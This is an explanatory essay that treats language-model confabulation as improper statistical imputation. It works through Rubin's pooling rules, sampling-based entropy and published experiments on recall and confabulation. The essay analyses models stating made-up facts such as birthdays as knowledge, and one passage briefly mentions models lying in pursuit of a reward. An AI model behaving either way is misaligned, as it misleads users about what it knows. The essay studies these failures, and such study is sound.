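# Confabulation in language models as improper imputation of missing knowledge

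## How language models and statisticians fill gaps

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a user asks for a fact it lacks, it often supplies a plausible one in the same assured tone it uses for facts it has. Researchers call this confabulation, a term from neurology, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented events and believe them. Statisticians deliberately do something that looks similar. They often replace missing values in surveys and clinical trials with constructed ones, a practice called imputation. Over several decades, they have worked out when imputation is legitimate and how an analysis should account for the resulting uncertainty. Those rules may also apply to a model that makes up a fact.

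Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of the problem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### How a model produces an answer

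A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. For a question q, the probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

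p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ | q) = p(w₁ | q) × p(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. At temperature 0.5 these become about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and close to zero the top candidate is drawn every time. The draws also depend on a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more repeatable but adds no knowledge, so at temperature zero DeepSeek-V3 might have given the same wrong birthday three times.

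Each of these steps always produces an output. The conversion from scores to probabilities works for any input, so a question about an obscure person yields a complete distribution, just as a question about the capital of France does. The distribution for the obscure person may be nearly flat, with many dates about equally likely, but sampling from it still produces a date that looks the same in the text as any other.

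The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it gives high probability to the text in a very large corpus. The model learns that a date nearly always follows "was born on", whether or not it has seen the particular person's date of birth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that ideal training text should teach a model to spell correctly, but the model may still invent Kalai's birthday if the corpus lacks it.

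Next, in post-training, developers train the model further, for instance on human ratings of its answers, so that it behaves as an assistant. They often also try to make it admit ignorance. But "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other output, and the model produces it only where training has made it likely enough. Models fabricate much less often than early ones did, but they still do it. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model what PGGB stands for. They got three different wrong expansions, including the name of an investment fund that supposedly trades on the New York Stock Exchange.

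### What counts as confabulation

Hallucination is the broader term for any plausible falsehood that a model produces. A confabulation is a specific claim that a model makes up and states as fact when it lacks the knowledge.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation more strictly, as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model is asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Under identical instructions, it sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D.

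Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulation from three other sources of error. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text will repeat it consistently, but it has a false belief rather than a gap in its knowledge. A model may also "lie" in pursuit of a reward. Or it may have all the information it needs to answer and still fail systematically at reasoning or generalising. Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to put all of these under one heading, and their method, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, does not catch errors that a model makes consistently.

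Their definition rests on a symptom, but the symptom and a gap in knowledge can each occur without the other. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models went as high as 7. These answers are wrong and they vary, but no fact is missing, since the word is in the question. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to tokens, because a model that receives text in chunks has trouble counting letters. A model may also lack any information about somebody's birthday but strongly favour 1 January, and so give the same made-up date every time. The strict definition excludes that case, and it excludes lucky guesses too. About one random birthday in 365 will be right, even though the model had no better grounds for it than for any other date.

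### The blank cell

Here is an invented table with one value missing.

| Person | Sex | Height (cm) | R (height) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman | 164 | 1 |
| 2 | man | 181 | 1 |
| 3 | woman | ? | 0 |
| 4 | woman | 171 | 1 |

Statisticians write Y for the full data, which Carpenter and Kenward describe in *Missing value jargon* (2005) as "the data we intended to collect". Y has an observed part, Y_obs, and a missing part, Y_mis. In this table, Y_mis is a single number, the height of person 3. She has a height, but nobody wrote it down. The last column is the response indicator R, which is 1 where a value is present and 0 where it is missing.

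A statistician can always see R, the column that records which values are missing, but a language model has no comparable record of which facts it has.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the closest known thing to a signal for missing knowledge in a language model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a circuit that is active by default pushes the model to say that it has too little information to answer. When a question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress that circuit. For the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the circuit stays active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently answered that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but has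 no other information about the person. The signal therefore partly tracks whether a name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model has the particular fact. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

The analyst can drop person 3 from the table, fill in her height, or leave it blank. Many statistical packages drop incomplete cases by default, which is convenient but often wastes data. *Ad-hoc solutions*, a section of the statistician Stef van Buuren's textbook on imputation, cites an estimate that, on average, more than half of the records in political science data are incomplete.

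The analyst can keep the case by filling the empty cell, most simply with an average, which here is 167.5 cm if she uses the other two women. *Ad-hoc solutions* tests this method, called mean imputation, on daily air measurements from 1973. The standard deviation of ozone, a measure of its spread, fell from 33 to 28.7 because every filled day sat exactly at the mean. Predicting the missing ozone values from sunlight instead put all the filled points on a straight line, which raised the correlation between ozone and sunlight from 0.35 to 0.39. Van Buuren calls this second method "probably the most dangerous" of the simple ones. Both methods fill each gap with the best guess available, but they make the completed data look more orderly than reality.

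Leaving the gap visible has a long history outside statistics. *Historic overview*, from the same textbook, mentions a European world map of 1459 that shows fictitious continents in unexplored areas. A century later, mapmakers left large white areas instead. In a regression, the analyst can mark a gap by entering a zero and adding R to the model as an extra variable. This makes the gap visible, but it helps only if later steps use the marker correctly. The method can work for a baseline measurement in a randomised trial, under fairly strict conditions, but elsewhere it can badly bias the results even when few values are missing.

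In single imputation, an analyst fills each gap once and treats the filled-in value as observed data, so the usual formulas understate the uncertainty. In 1977 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed multiple imputation, after a colleague working on missing income data in a large US survey found that he could not calculate the variance properly. In this method, the analyst fills every gap several times with different random draws, runs the same analysis on each completed dataset, and pools the results, counting the variation between them as extra uncertainty.

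The draws should vary more when the observed data leave more uncertainty about the missing value. *Multiple imputation in a nutshell* gives two examples. If a survey respondent can walk but skipped the question about getting up from a chair, the missing answer is almost certainly yes, so nearly every draw will be yes. If the data show only that a person is a woman, the draws for her height should vary a lot.

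### Four kinds of missing knowledge

In the table, "missing" means only that a value exists but the dataset lacks it, whereas with a language model the word can mean at least four things.

| What is wrong | Example question | Counterpart in a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is absent from the prompt | What does AFC stand for? (asked about a paragraph that the user left out) | A blank cell that another document could fill |
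| The fact is absent from the training text | What is Adam Kalai's birthday? | A blank cell for a value that nobody recorded |
| The fact was in the training text but the model does not recall it | Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club? | A value in the file that the software fails to read |
| No such fact exists | In which year did Hungary win the men's football World Cup? | A cell that should not be there |

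The AFC question comes from an experiment on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions that each come with a paragraph containing the answer. The paragraph for this question is about Super Bowl 50, an American football final. With the paragraph in the prompt, the model answered "American Football Conference". Without it, the model repeatedly answered with the Asian Football Confederation, a real organisation with the same initials. The model had stored an answer, but the prompt didn't specify which AFC the user meant.

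Placing the birthday question in its row assumes that no training document gives the date. Outsiders can rarely check this, because developers seldom publish their training data, and a wrong answer looks the same whether the fact was missing from the data or was there but the model cannot retrieve it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate those two cases by testing models' answers about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The Boardwalk question, whose answer is Oasis, is their example. A model may correctly say where Oasis played their first gig and still fail to name the band when given the venue. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article text up to the point where the answer appears and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article,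 two in each direction. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

If that is right, much of what looks like ignorance in the best models is a retrieval problem, and the proper response to a blank may be to search harder before filling or flagging it. The study may overstate the share of recall failures, though, because it counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded on either of two storage tasks, but as known only if the model succeeded on all four recall questions. Its facts also came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training. A model could easily have failed to store a birthday that appears in a single obituary.

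The World Cup question fits the statistical picture worst, because the notation assumes that Y_mis exists and here it does not. Hungary lost the finals of 1938 and 1954 and has never won, so a model that answers "1954" has filled a cell that has no true value. Spreading the draws over several years would not help, and the only good answer is to say that the question's premise is false.

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (Van Buuren, May 2026) is, to Van Buuren's knowledge, the first work to compare language models explicitly with imputation. It treats each sampled answer as one filled-in version of the missing information, so asking a model the same question ten times resembles imputing a dataset ten times. The paper's experiment, the source of the AFC question, removes text from the prompt and so covers only the first row of the table. Van Buuren also notes a difference in purpose. In multiple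 imputation, the filled values are an intermediate step, and person 3's height is imputed only so that the average and its margin of error can be estimated correctly. Someone who asks a model for a birthday wants the birthday itself, and usually sees only one sampled answer.

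## Proper imputation, and whether confabulation is the improper kind

Multiple imputation produces several completed datasets, and so several answers to the same question. In 1987 Rubin published formulas for combining these answers into one estimate with a margin of error, and the conditions that the filled-in values must meet for that margin to be right. He called imputation that meets these conditions proper. A language model that makes up a birthday and states it as fact seems to violate them, but the comparison needs care because Rubin wrote them for averages and slopes rather than single facts.

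### Rubin's rules

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate a quantity Q, such as the mean income of a population. She fills the gaps in her data m times and runs the same analysis on each completed dataset. Each run gives an estimate Q̂ and a variance U, which is the square of the standard error she would report if nothing had been missing. *Why and when multiple imputation works*, a section of Van Buuren's textbook, gives the rules for pooling the runs:

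Q̄ = (Q̂₁ + … + Q̂ₘ) / m

Ū = (U₁ + … + Uₘ) / m

B = [(Q̂₁ − Q̄)² + … + (Q̂ₘ − Q̄)²] / (m − 1)

T = Ū + (1 + 1/m) B

Q̄ is the pooled estimate. Ū, the within-imputation variance, measures the ordinary uncertainty of having a sample instead of the whole population. B, the between-imputation variance, measures how much the missing values make the estimates differ between completed datasets. The total T includes an extra B/m because the average of only a few imputations would come out slightly differently if she ran the procedure again.

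Five completed datasets might give estimates of 10, 12, 11, 14 and 13, each with a variance of 4. Their mean is 12. The squared distances from the mean add up to 4 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10, so B = 10/4 = 2.5. The total variance is T = 4 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 7, and the standard error is √7, or about 2.65.

An analyst who filled the gaps only once would report a standard error of 2.0. If she got the first dataset, her 95 percent interval would run from about 6.1 to 13.9, while the pooled interval runs from about 6.5 to 17.5. She could not tell from her results that another draw could have given 14 instead of 10.

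The share of the total variance that comes from the missing values, written λ, is 3/7 here, or 43 percent. When λ is above one half, the imputation model influences the final result more than the analysis model does.

### What makes an imputation proper

The pooling formula gives the right total only if the draws vary by the right amount. Rubin's definition of proper imputation makes this precise with a thought experiment. Keep the complete sample fixed, let the process that creates the gaps run again and again, and impute and pool each time. Murray (2018), in *Multiple Imputation*, a review of the field, gives three conditions that generally suffice:

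- The pooled estimate Q̄ averages out to the estimate that the complete sample would have given.
- The within variance Ū averages out to the variance that the complete sample would have given.
- The between variance B averages out to the actual variance of Q̄ across the repetitions.

A weaker standard, "confidence proper", allows B to be too large, because intervals that are too wide still contain the truth often enough. Murray stresses that imputations are proper only for a particular estimand and assumed missingness mechanism. An analyst who fills gaps in a very skewed variable by drawing from a normal distribution may get a valid estimate of the mean but an invalid estimate of the 95th percentile from the same draws.

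When B is wrong in practice, it is usually too small. *How to generate multiple imputations* illustrates this with the weekly gas consumption and outdoor temperature that a Mr Whiteside recorded at his house in south-east England around 1960. Suppose the gas reading is missing for a week that averaged 5°C. A regression line through the other weeks, 5.49 − 0.29 × temperature, gives 4.04 thousand cubic feet.

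The analyst could fill in 4.04, the mean for a week at that temperature. This is the best single guess, but it is the same in every copy of the dataset, so B is zero. She could instead add random noise to the mean, since real weeks scatter around the regression line with a standard deviation of 0.86. One such draw looks like a real week, but she cannot calculate B from a single completed dataset. She can calculate it from many draws, but it will be too small because they all use the same line, and another set of weeks would have given a slightly different one. To impute properly, she has to vary the line between draws as well, either by drawing its parameters from a Bayesian posterior distribution (the range of values that the data leave plausible) or by refitting it to a random resample of the observed weeks.

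A simpler invented example shows the size of each shortfall. A researcher samples 100 women to estimate the mean height of a population, but half of the heights are missing for reasons unrelated to height. Heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm. With all 100 values, the variance of the mean would be 10²/100 = 1 cm². With 50, it is 10²/50 = 2 cm². Imputation adds no information, so the correct standard error after imputing is still √2, or about 1.41 cm.

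| How she fills the gaps | Standard error she reports (cm) | Actual standard error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| The observed mean in every gap | 0.70 | 1.41 |
| One random draw per gap | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Many draws around a fixed mean | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| Many draws, with the mean redrawn each time | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The calculation ignores the small uncertainty about the standard deviation. Filling in the mean shrinks the spread of the data so much that the researcher reports a smaller error than she would with no gaps. A single random draw keeps the spread but adds noise that she doesn't report. Many draws around a fixed mean give B = 0.5 instead of 1, because they leave out her uncertainty about the mean itself. If that mean is 1 cm too high, all 50 filled-in heights tend to be too high together, so the error does not average out.

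### Imputation is not prediction

Filling in the mean fails even though no other method comes closer to the missing values. *Imputation is not prediction*, a textbook section titled with Van Buuren's maxim, tests this by simulation. Values predicted from a regression line had a root mean squared error of 0.725, while random draws around the same line had an error of 1.025. The true value lies off the line by a random amount, and a random draw lies off it by a second, independent amount, so the expected squared error doubles. Although prediction is more accurate by this measure, the regression slope that an analyst then calculates from the predicted values is biased and its confidence interval is too short.

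Van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, tested the effect of replacing missing values with predictions in samples of 1,000 records, where half of one variable was missing and the predictors were weak. Prediction cut the variable's standard deviation from 1.04 to 0.82 and raised its correlation with the main predictor from 0.48 to 0.60. Only 5.4 percent of cases lay above a threshold that 10 percent should exceed, so a health agency using such a method to count obese people would miss nearly half of them. Random draws reproduced all three original values almost exactly, but with twice the squared error.

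Predictive filling can do worse than ignoring the incomplete cases. In *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation*, Näf (2026) used several methods to estimate a 10th percentile in a deliberately difficult simulation. Two popular predictive methods gave less accurate estimates than the observed values alone, while three methods that draw imputed values at random came close to the true percentile.

A language model is a predictive method at temperature zero, while at temperature 1 it draws from its own distribution. Suppose a researcher studying the seasons of birth asks a model for the birthdays of a thousand people whose dates it lacks, and the model's distribution over dates is almost flat with a slight preference for 1 January. At temperature zero, all thousand people get 1 January. At temperature 1, the dates spread over the year and the researcher gets a far more realistic table, though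 nearly every individual date is wrong in both cases.

For someone with a single question, though, prediction is the better policy. If a model assigns accurate probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent to three candidate answers, always giving the top answer is right 60 percent of the time, while drawing at random according to those probabilities is right only 46 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). The maxim has a similar limit in statistics. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) reports that when the goal is to predict an outcome from incomplete records, filling gaps with the mean is sound in theory and has no clear downside on average in practice. So the maxim gives no reason for a model to answer a birthday question at random. It is still relevant to that question because even the best available guess doesn't show how far off it may be.

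### Repeated sampling as multiple imputation

Asking a model the same question many times gives some idea of that. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, Van Buuren matches the parts of multiple imputation to those of repeated sampling.

| Multiple imputation | Sampling a language model m times |
|---|---|
| Estimand Q | The correct answer to the question |
| Complete predictors, observed and missing | The full context, only part of which is in the prompt |
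| Imputation model | The model's implicit distribution over the missing context |
| Analysis model | The model's distribution over answers, given the context |
| Estimate from each completed dataset | Each sampled answer |
| Pooled estimate Q̄ | The share of samples that give each answer |
| Within variance Ū | The log-probability of a single answer (not used) |
| Between variance B | Response entropy |
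| Total variance T | Not estimated |

Response entropy replaces B because most answers are words, which have no mean from which to calculate a variance. If pₖ is the share of samples that give answer k, the entropy is H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday give an entropy of log 3, or about 1.10. Three identical dates would give zero. When the answer is a number, such as a dose or a test score, an analyst can apply Rubin's rules directly. In Van Buuren's example, a model reads an incomplete report from a child's caregiver and produces a developmental score. Pooling the scores from repeated runs would give a range.

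Ordinary multiple imputation fills in the missing values before the analysis, producing completed datasets that anyone can inspect. A language model combines the two steps. When a model without the Super Bowl paragraph expands AFC as the Asian Football Confederation, it has in effect assumed a context about Asian football, but it never writes that context down. If it did, the user could see the mistake at once. Combining the steps also leaves no obvious place for a marker like the response indicator R.

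The row for Ū is the weakest in the table. A survey estimate would be somewhat uncertain even with no missing data, because it comes from a sample, but a birthday is certain once somebody has the record. Ū is then zero, so λ equals 1 whenever the model's sampled answers disagree, however slightly. The log-probability of a single answer cannot serve as Ū either. Minus that log-probability, averaged over many draws at temperature 1, is the entropy of the model's answers, so adding it to the disagreement between answers would count the same uncertainty twice.

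Van Buuren then proposes testing whether a system's uncertainty grows as information goes missing, as a proper system's should, and applies the test to a model by shortening its prompts. This is a weaker requirement than Rubin's. In the height example, draws around a fixed mean pass the test because their B rises from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75 when 25, 50 and 75 of the 100 heights are missing. But the correct values are 0.33, 1 and 3, so the method's B falls further below the correct value as more heights go missing.

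Van Buuren also suspects that softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, makes models overconfident by concentrating probability on the top answer, and suggests an alternative based on a statistical technique that fills each gap with the observed value of a similar case, a "donor". The diagnosis is doubtful because softmax turns nearly equal scores into nearly equal probabilities, and the scores come from training. Using donors doesn't guarantee proper imputation either. Murray notes that simple donor methods understate B unless the analyst resamples the donor pool before each round.

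### The argument, premise by premise

With these definitions, the case for calling confabulation improper imputation runs as follows:

1. The model lacks the fact.
2. It outputs one draw from its distribution over possible answers.
3. It presents the draw as knowledge.
4. Proper imputation forbids hiding the uncertainty that comes from missing values.
5. Therefore confabulation is improper imputation.

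One objection to the claim that the model lacks the fact is that it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues found that the best models store obscure facts at a rate only a few percentage points below that for popular ones, but that the gap in recall often exceeds 25 points. Models have therefore often stored the answers to the obscure questions on which one would most expect them to make things up, at least when the facts come from Wikipedia.

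Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested recall in 16 open models by supplying the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. Among questions whose answers have at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy. A model might sometimes guess the rest of an answer from its first token, but most of the errors that the correct token fixed were also ones the model could fix by reasoning before it answered, which suggests that the knowledge was there. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports more extreme cases, in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

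Given these findings, the premise should be that the model fails to retrieve the fact. This can still be treated as imputation. If a spreadsheet contains a height and the software fails to read it, whatever the software puts in the cell is still an imputation, though a poor one. Murray advises imputers to use as much of the relevant information as possible, because leaving out a variable that matters biases the filled-in values. For the user, the result is much the same whether the fact is missing or the model fails to retrieve it. The cases in *Inside-Out* also show that samples can misrepresent what a model has stored, since the correct answer may be absent from all of them.

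The next premise, that the model outputs one draw, holds for most conversations with a chatbot. At temperature zero, however, the model has the same shortcoming as mean-filling, and temperatures between zero and 1 have it to a lesser degree. An application can also sample several answers and compare them before it shows one. A single draw is not a fault in itself, since one random fill per gap was enough to reproduce the correlations in Van Buuren's simulation. It becomes a problem when someone calculates a margin of error from that one fill or leaves the margin out.

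The third premise is true by definition, because a model that gives a date and labels it a guess has not confabulated in the sense used here. The argument depends mostly on this premise. Statistical agencies often publish constructed values, and some disclose that they do. *Inference with Imputed Data* (Manski 2022) quotes a US Census Bureau document on its housing survey as a rare frank admission. The document explains that the bureau fills in most missing answers by copying one from a similar household. It adds that the bureau "does not know how close the imputed values are to the actual values". The copied answers may be no more accurate than a chatbot's guesses, but anyone who reads the document knows they were copied.

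Even the earliest imputers made some adjustment for the values they filled in. *Historic overview* describes how Allan and Wishart, in 1930, replaced a missing value with a single best estimate and then subtracted one degree of freedom from the analysis, as if they had one observation fewer. The correction was crude, but it kept them from counting the estimate as evidence. A language model makes no such correction when it states a made-up birthday in the same tone as a known one.

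A more technical objection to the premise about what proper imputation forbids is that Rubin's conditions don't strictly apply to a single answer. They concern how an estimate behaves when the process that creates the gaps is repeated many times. A single confabulated birthday has no average over repetitions, so it is neither proper nor improper, just as a single coin toss is neither fair nor biased.

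The label "improper" fits the practice that produces confabulated answers. Suppose that whenever a model cannot retrieve an answer, it gives a single draw with no sign of doubt. Its answers would vary if different documents had been missing from its training text, but the variance it conveys to the user is zero. This violates Rubin's third condition for any quantity that depends on those answers. A user who knows that the model is right about such questions 70 percent of the time can allow for errors in general, but cannot tell which answers to doubt.

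In some uses of language models, the conditions for proper imputation apply literally. A company might have a model fill in missing birth dates in a customer database and then estimate the average age of its customers. If the company has each date filled in once and treats the results as real records, it has done single imputation, and its margin of error will be too small because the calculation ignores the uncertainty about the missing dates.

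### Samples from fixed weights

A company that wanted to do better could run the model ten times per customer and apply Rubin's rules. But all ten runs use the same weights, another name for the model's parameters. This resembles drawing ten values around one fixed regression line. Under proper imputation the analyst draws a new set of parameters θ before each round of filling, which amounts to sampling from

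P(Y_mis | Y_obs) = ∫ P(Y_mis | θ, Y_obs) P(θ | Y_obs) dθ

The second factor represents uncertainty about the parameters. A language model has one set of parameters, θ, so its samples seem to omit that uncertainty.

One reply is that a well-trained predictor may already average over parameters in its output. Suppose a developer trains a model on many short sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with its own unknown bias, with all biases equally common. After two heads, the best prediction over many such coins is a 3/4 chance of heads, whereas the naive estimate is that the coin always lands heads. The 3/4 is an average over all the biases the coin might have, weighted by how likely each makes two heads. A model with fixed weights can learn to output 3/4, so its probability includes uncertainty about the bias without anyone redrawing the weights. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty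 Over Latent Concepts* (2024) traces to the statistician Bruno de Finetti the general principle that a full set of such predictive probabilities is enough to define a Bayesian model, with no separate list of parameters.

A single prediction doesn't show how uncertain the model is about the coin. A probability of 3/4 for the next flip could come from uncertainty about the coin's bias or from a coin known to land heads three times in four. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the inability to tell these situations apart as a fundamental limitation of one-step generation. Generating many steps can distinguish them if the model adds each simulated flip to the sequence before predicting the next. When the bias is uncertain, another head moves the prediction to 4/5 and a tail moves it to 3/5. Each long run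 then settles on its own share of heads, and the spread of those shares across runs is the uncertainty about the coin. When the bias is known, every run settles on 3/4.

This is multiple imputation in another form, with the future flips as the missing data. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) describes a table of a whole population in which most rows have missing values. A predictive model fills in the missing values many times, and the statistic of interest is calculated on each completed table. Its variation across the tables exactly matches the Bayesian uncertainty about it. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) notes that when the predictions are those of a Bayesian model, the method is the same as the sampling used in multiple imputation.

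The reply may be of limited help with birthdays, for two reasons. First, the theory assumes exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the observations doesn't affect their probability, and Mittal and colleagues prove that some recent model designs intended for such data cannot guarantee this property. Second, the model infers the coin's bias from its input, whereas its knowledge of people's birthdays is stored in its weights. Even if it averages perfectly over the coin's possible biases, it does not necessarily average over the other weights it might have had after training on slightly different text.

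Failing to redraw the mean may not matter much for a single question. In the height example, one draw around the fixed mean has a variance of 100, and redrawing the mean first raises that only to 102. For the average of the whole sample, however, redrawing the mean doubles B, because all the filled-in values share the same error. The omission therefore matters more for the company filling its database with separate calls to a model than for a person asking for one date. It also matters more when there is little data. If the researcher had only two observed heights, redrawing the mean would raise the variance of one draw from 100 to 150, and a model asked about an obscure person may be closer to that case.

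A second reply comes from von Hippel and Bartlett (2021). In *Maximum Likelihood Multiple Imputation*, they estimate the imputation model's parameters once and use the same values for every imputation, instead of redrawing them each time. Rubin's formula then gives variances that are too small, which is why Rubin labelled the method improper. But the shortfall is predictable, so they change the formula. With fixed parameters, the ratio B/Ū estimates the fraction of information that is missing. Dividing Ū by one minus that fraction gives the correct variance, apart from the usual B/m term. In the height example, Ū is 1 and B is 0.5, so the corrected variance is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which is the right value.

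The method is faster than drawing parameters from a posterior distribution, and its estimates are slightly more precise. It needs 5 imputations when half the information is missing, but about 300 when 90% is missing. It also assumes that the imputation and analysis models are compatible and correct. Still, it shows that "improper" describes the combination of draws and formula, and that an analyst can sometimes correct the formula instead of the draws.

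The correction is harder to apply to language models because it divides by Ū, which is zero for a plain fact. Von Hippel and Bartlett offer another version that needs no Ū, in which the analyst resamples the data, refits the imputation model to each resample and imputes each one twice. For a language model's own weights, that would mean training the model from scratch on dozens of resampled versions of its corpus. Sampling from fixed weights therefore does not rule out valid inference in principle, but this work provides no correction that takes little compute.

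### Why Bayesian draws are not enough

Even if a developer could redraw the weights, doing so would not guarantee proper imputations. Nielsen (2003), in *Proper and Improper Multiple Imputation*, showed that Bayesian multiple imputation is not proper in general, and argued that it is inefficient even when it is proper. Meng and Romero (2003), in *Discussion*, a reply published with the article, called the first point "obviously correct", since a careless Bayesian analysis can do as much harm as any other. They attributed much of the failure in Nielsen's counterexamples to the analysis that follows the imputation.

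Rubin's formula assumes that an estimate gets less precise when data go missing, but this isn't true of some common procedures. Ordinary least-squares regression, for instance, gives noisy observations the same weight as precise ones. If the missing observations are the noisy ones, the estimate may be more precise without them, and adding B to Ū then gives the wrong total. This problem seems limited in practice. According to *Historic overview*, Rubin's variance estimate is usually too large when it is biased, and Rubin found that the resulting confidence intervals still worked across a wide range of realistic cases.

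Manski, an economist, makes a more basic criticism. In Rubin's theory, the analyst specifies a distribution for the missing values given the observed ones, then seeks an average over that distribution. Because the average is hard to calculate exactly, she approximates it by drawing many values at random, a standard technique called Monte Carlo integration. For Manski, the word "multiple" is only another name for this technique. More draws bring the result closer to the average under the assumed distribution, but they don't make that distribution more accurate. In Rubin's formula, more imputations shrink only the B/m term.

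The first of Rubin's three conditions for "proper" imputation compares the pooled estimate with the one that complete data would have given, so a badly wrong distribution fails it. Manski, who admits to finding Rubin's discussion hard to follow, understates the definition when he takes it to mean only that the draws converge on whatever the analyst assumed. But an analyst with a real dataset cannot check the first condition directly, because she doesn't have the complete data. She has to rely on an assumption about the missing values, usually that they resemble the observed ones in similar cases, and Manski complains that researchers rarely defend it.

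The criticism applies more strongly to language models, whose distribution over answers comes from training and was not specified by anyone. Sampling a model a thousand times estimates that distribution very accurately. But if the model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong date, pooling the samples will give that date with almost no reported uncertainty.

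## Whether disagreement between samples shows what a model lacks

Repeated sampling can reveal a gap in a model's knowledge only if the model's answers vary more when it lacks the relevant information. Van Buuren tested this by removing the information himself, so that he knew how much was missing.

### Removing the context

Van Buuren took 400 paragraphs from SQuAD and one question about each. He gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the whole paragraph, its first 50, 30 or 10 percent, or none of it. At each level, the model answered the question ten times in one to three words, at temperature 0.7. He requested each answer separately because answers generated in one batch might resemble each other more.

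From the ten answers he calculated response entropy, H, and a second measure, sampling-based confidence:

c = max pₖ

Here pₖ is again the share of samples that give answer k, so confidence is the share of the most common answer. Entropy also depends on how the remaining samples are spread. If a model gives each of two dates five times, its confidence is 0.5 and its entropy is 0.69. If it gives one date five times and five other dates once each, its confidence is still 0.5 but its entropy rises to 1.50.

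A third measure, the resolution ratio, shows how much of the uncertainty a given amount of text C removes:

ρ(C) = max(H₀ − H(C), 0) / H₀

H₀ is the entropy with no text. One question was about the theme of Super Bowl 50. With the paragraph, the model always answered "Golden anniversary", so its entropy was zero. Without it, the model invented several themes, including "Celebration of Champions" and "Legacy Game", and its entropy was about 1.33. The paragraph resolved all of the uncertainty, so the ratio is 1. When H₀ is zero, Van Buuren sets the ratio to zero.

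Entropy passed the test, rising each time he shortened the text. Across all 400 questions, the full paragraph removed about 80 percent of the baseline entropy. Confidence fell much more slowly. In a subset of 148 questions that depended heavily on the paragraph, accuracy fell to 0.05 while confidence was still 0.52, about ten times too high if read as the chance of a correct answer.

The contrast makes entropy look better than it is. Entropy cannot be overconfident in the same sense, because no value of entropy corresponds to "right half the time". It is fairer to compare how well each measure predicts accuracy across questions. With half the paragraph, entropy explained 24.3 percent of the variance in accuracy and confidence explained 18.6 percent. With a tenth of the paragraph, the figures were 24.9 and 21.2 percent. Entropy was the better predictor in both cases, but it left about three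 quarters of the variance unexplained.

The experiment also has narrower limits, most of which Van Buuren acknowledges. He tested one small model that is now old, and he removed information only by cutting off the end of the paragraph. He compared answers as strings of characters, so two phrasings of the same answer counted as a disagreement. He chose the subset of 148 partly by entropy, which had to be at least 0.5 without the paragraph and at most 0.05 with it, so entropy was bound to fall in that subset when the model received the paragraph. The full sample, which was not selected by entropy, showed the same pattern more weakly.

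### When the samples agree without the text

Van Buuren also sorted the 400 questions by what the model did when it had no paragraph. The first three rows of this table contain only questions that the model always answered correctly with the full text.

| Answers without the paragraph | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer every time | 54 | 13.5% |
| The same wrong answer every time | 41 | 10.2% |
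| Different answers | 175 | 43.8% |
| Other patterns | 130 | 32.5% |

For most of the questions in the first three rows, the answers varied once the text was gone. When the answers agreed, that was a poor indicator of whether the model was right. The model gave the same answer every time for 95 questions, and 41 of those answers (43 percent) were wrong.

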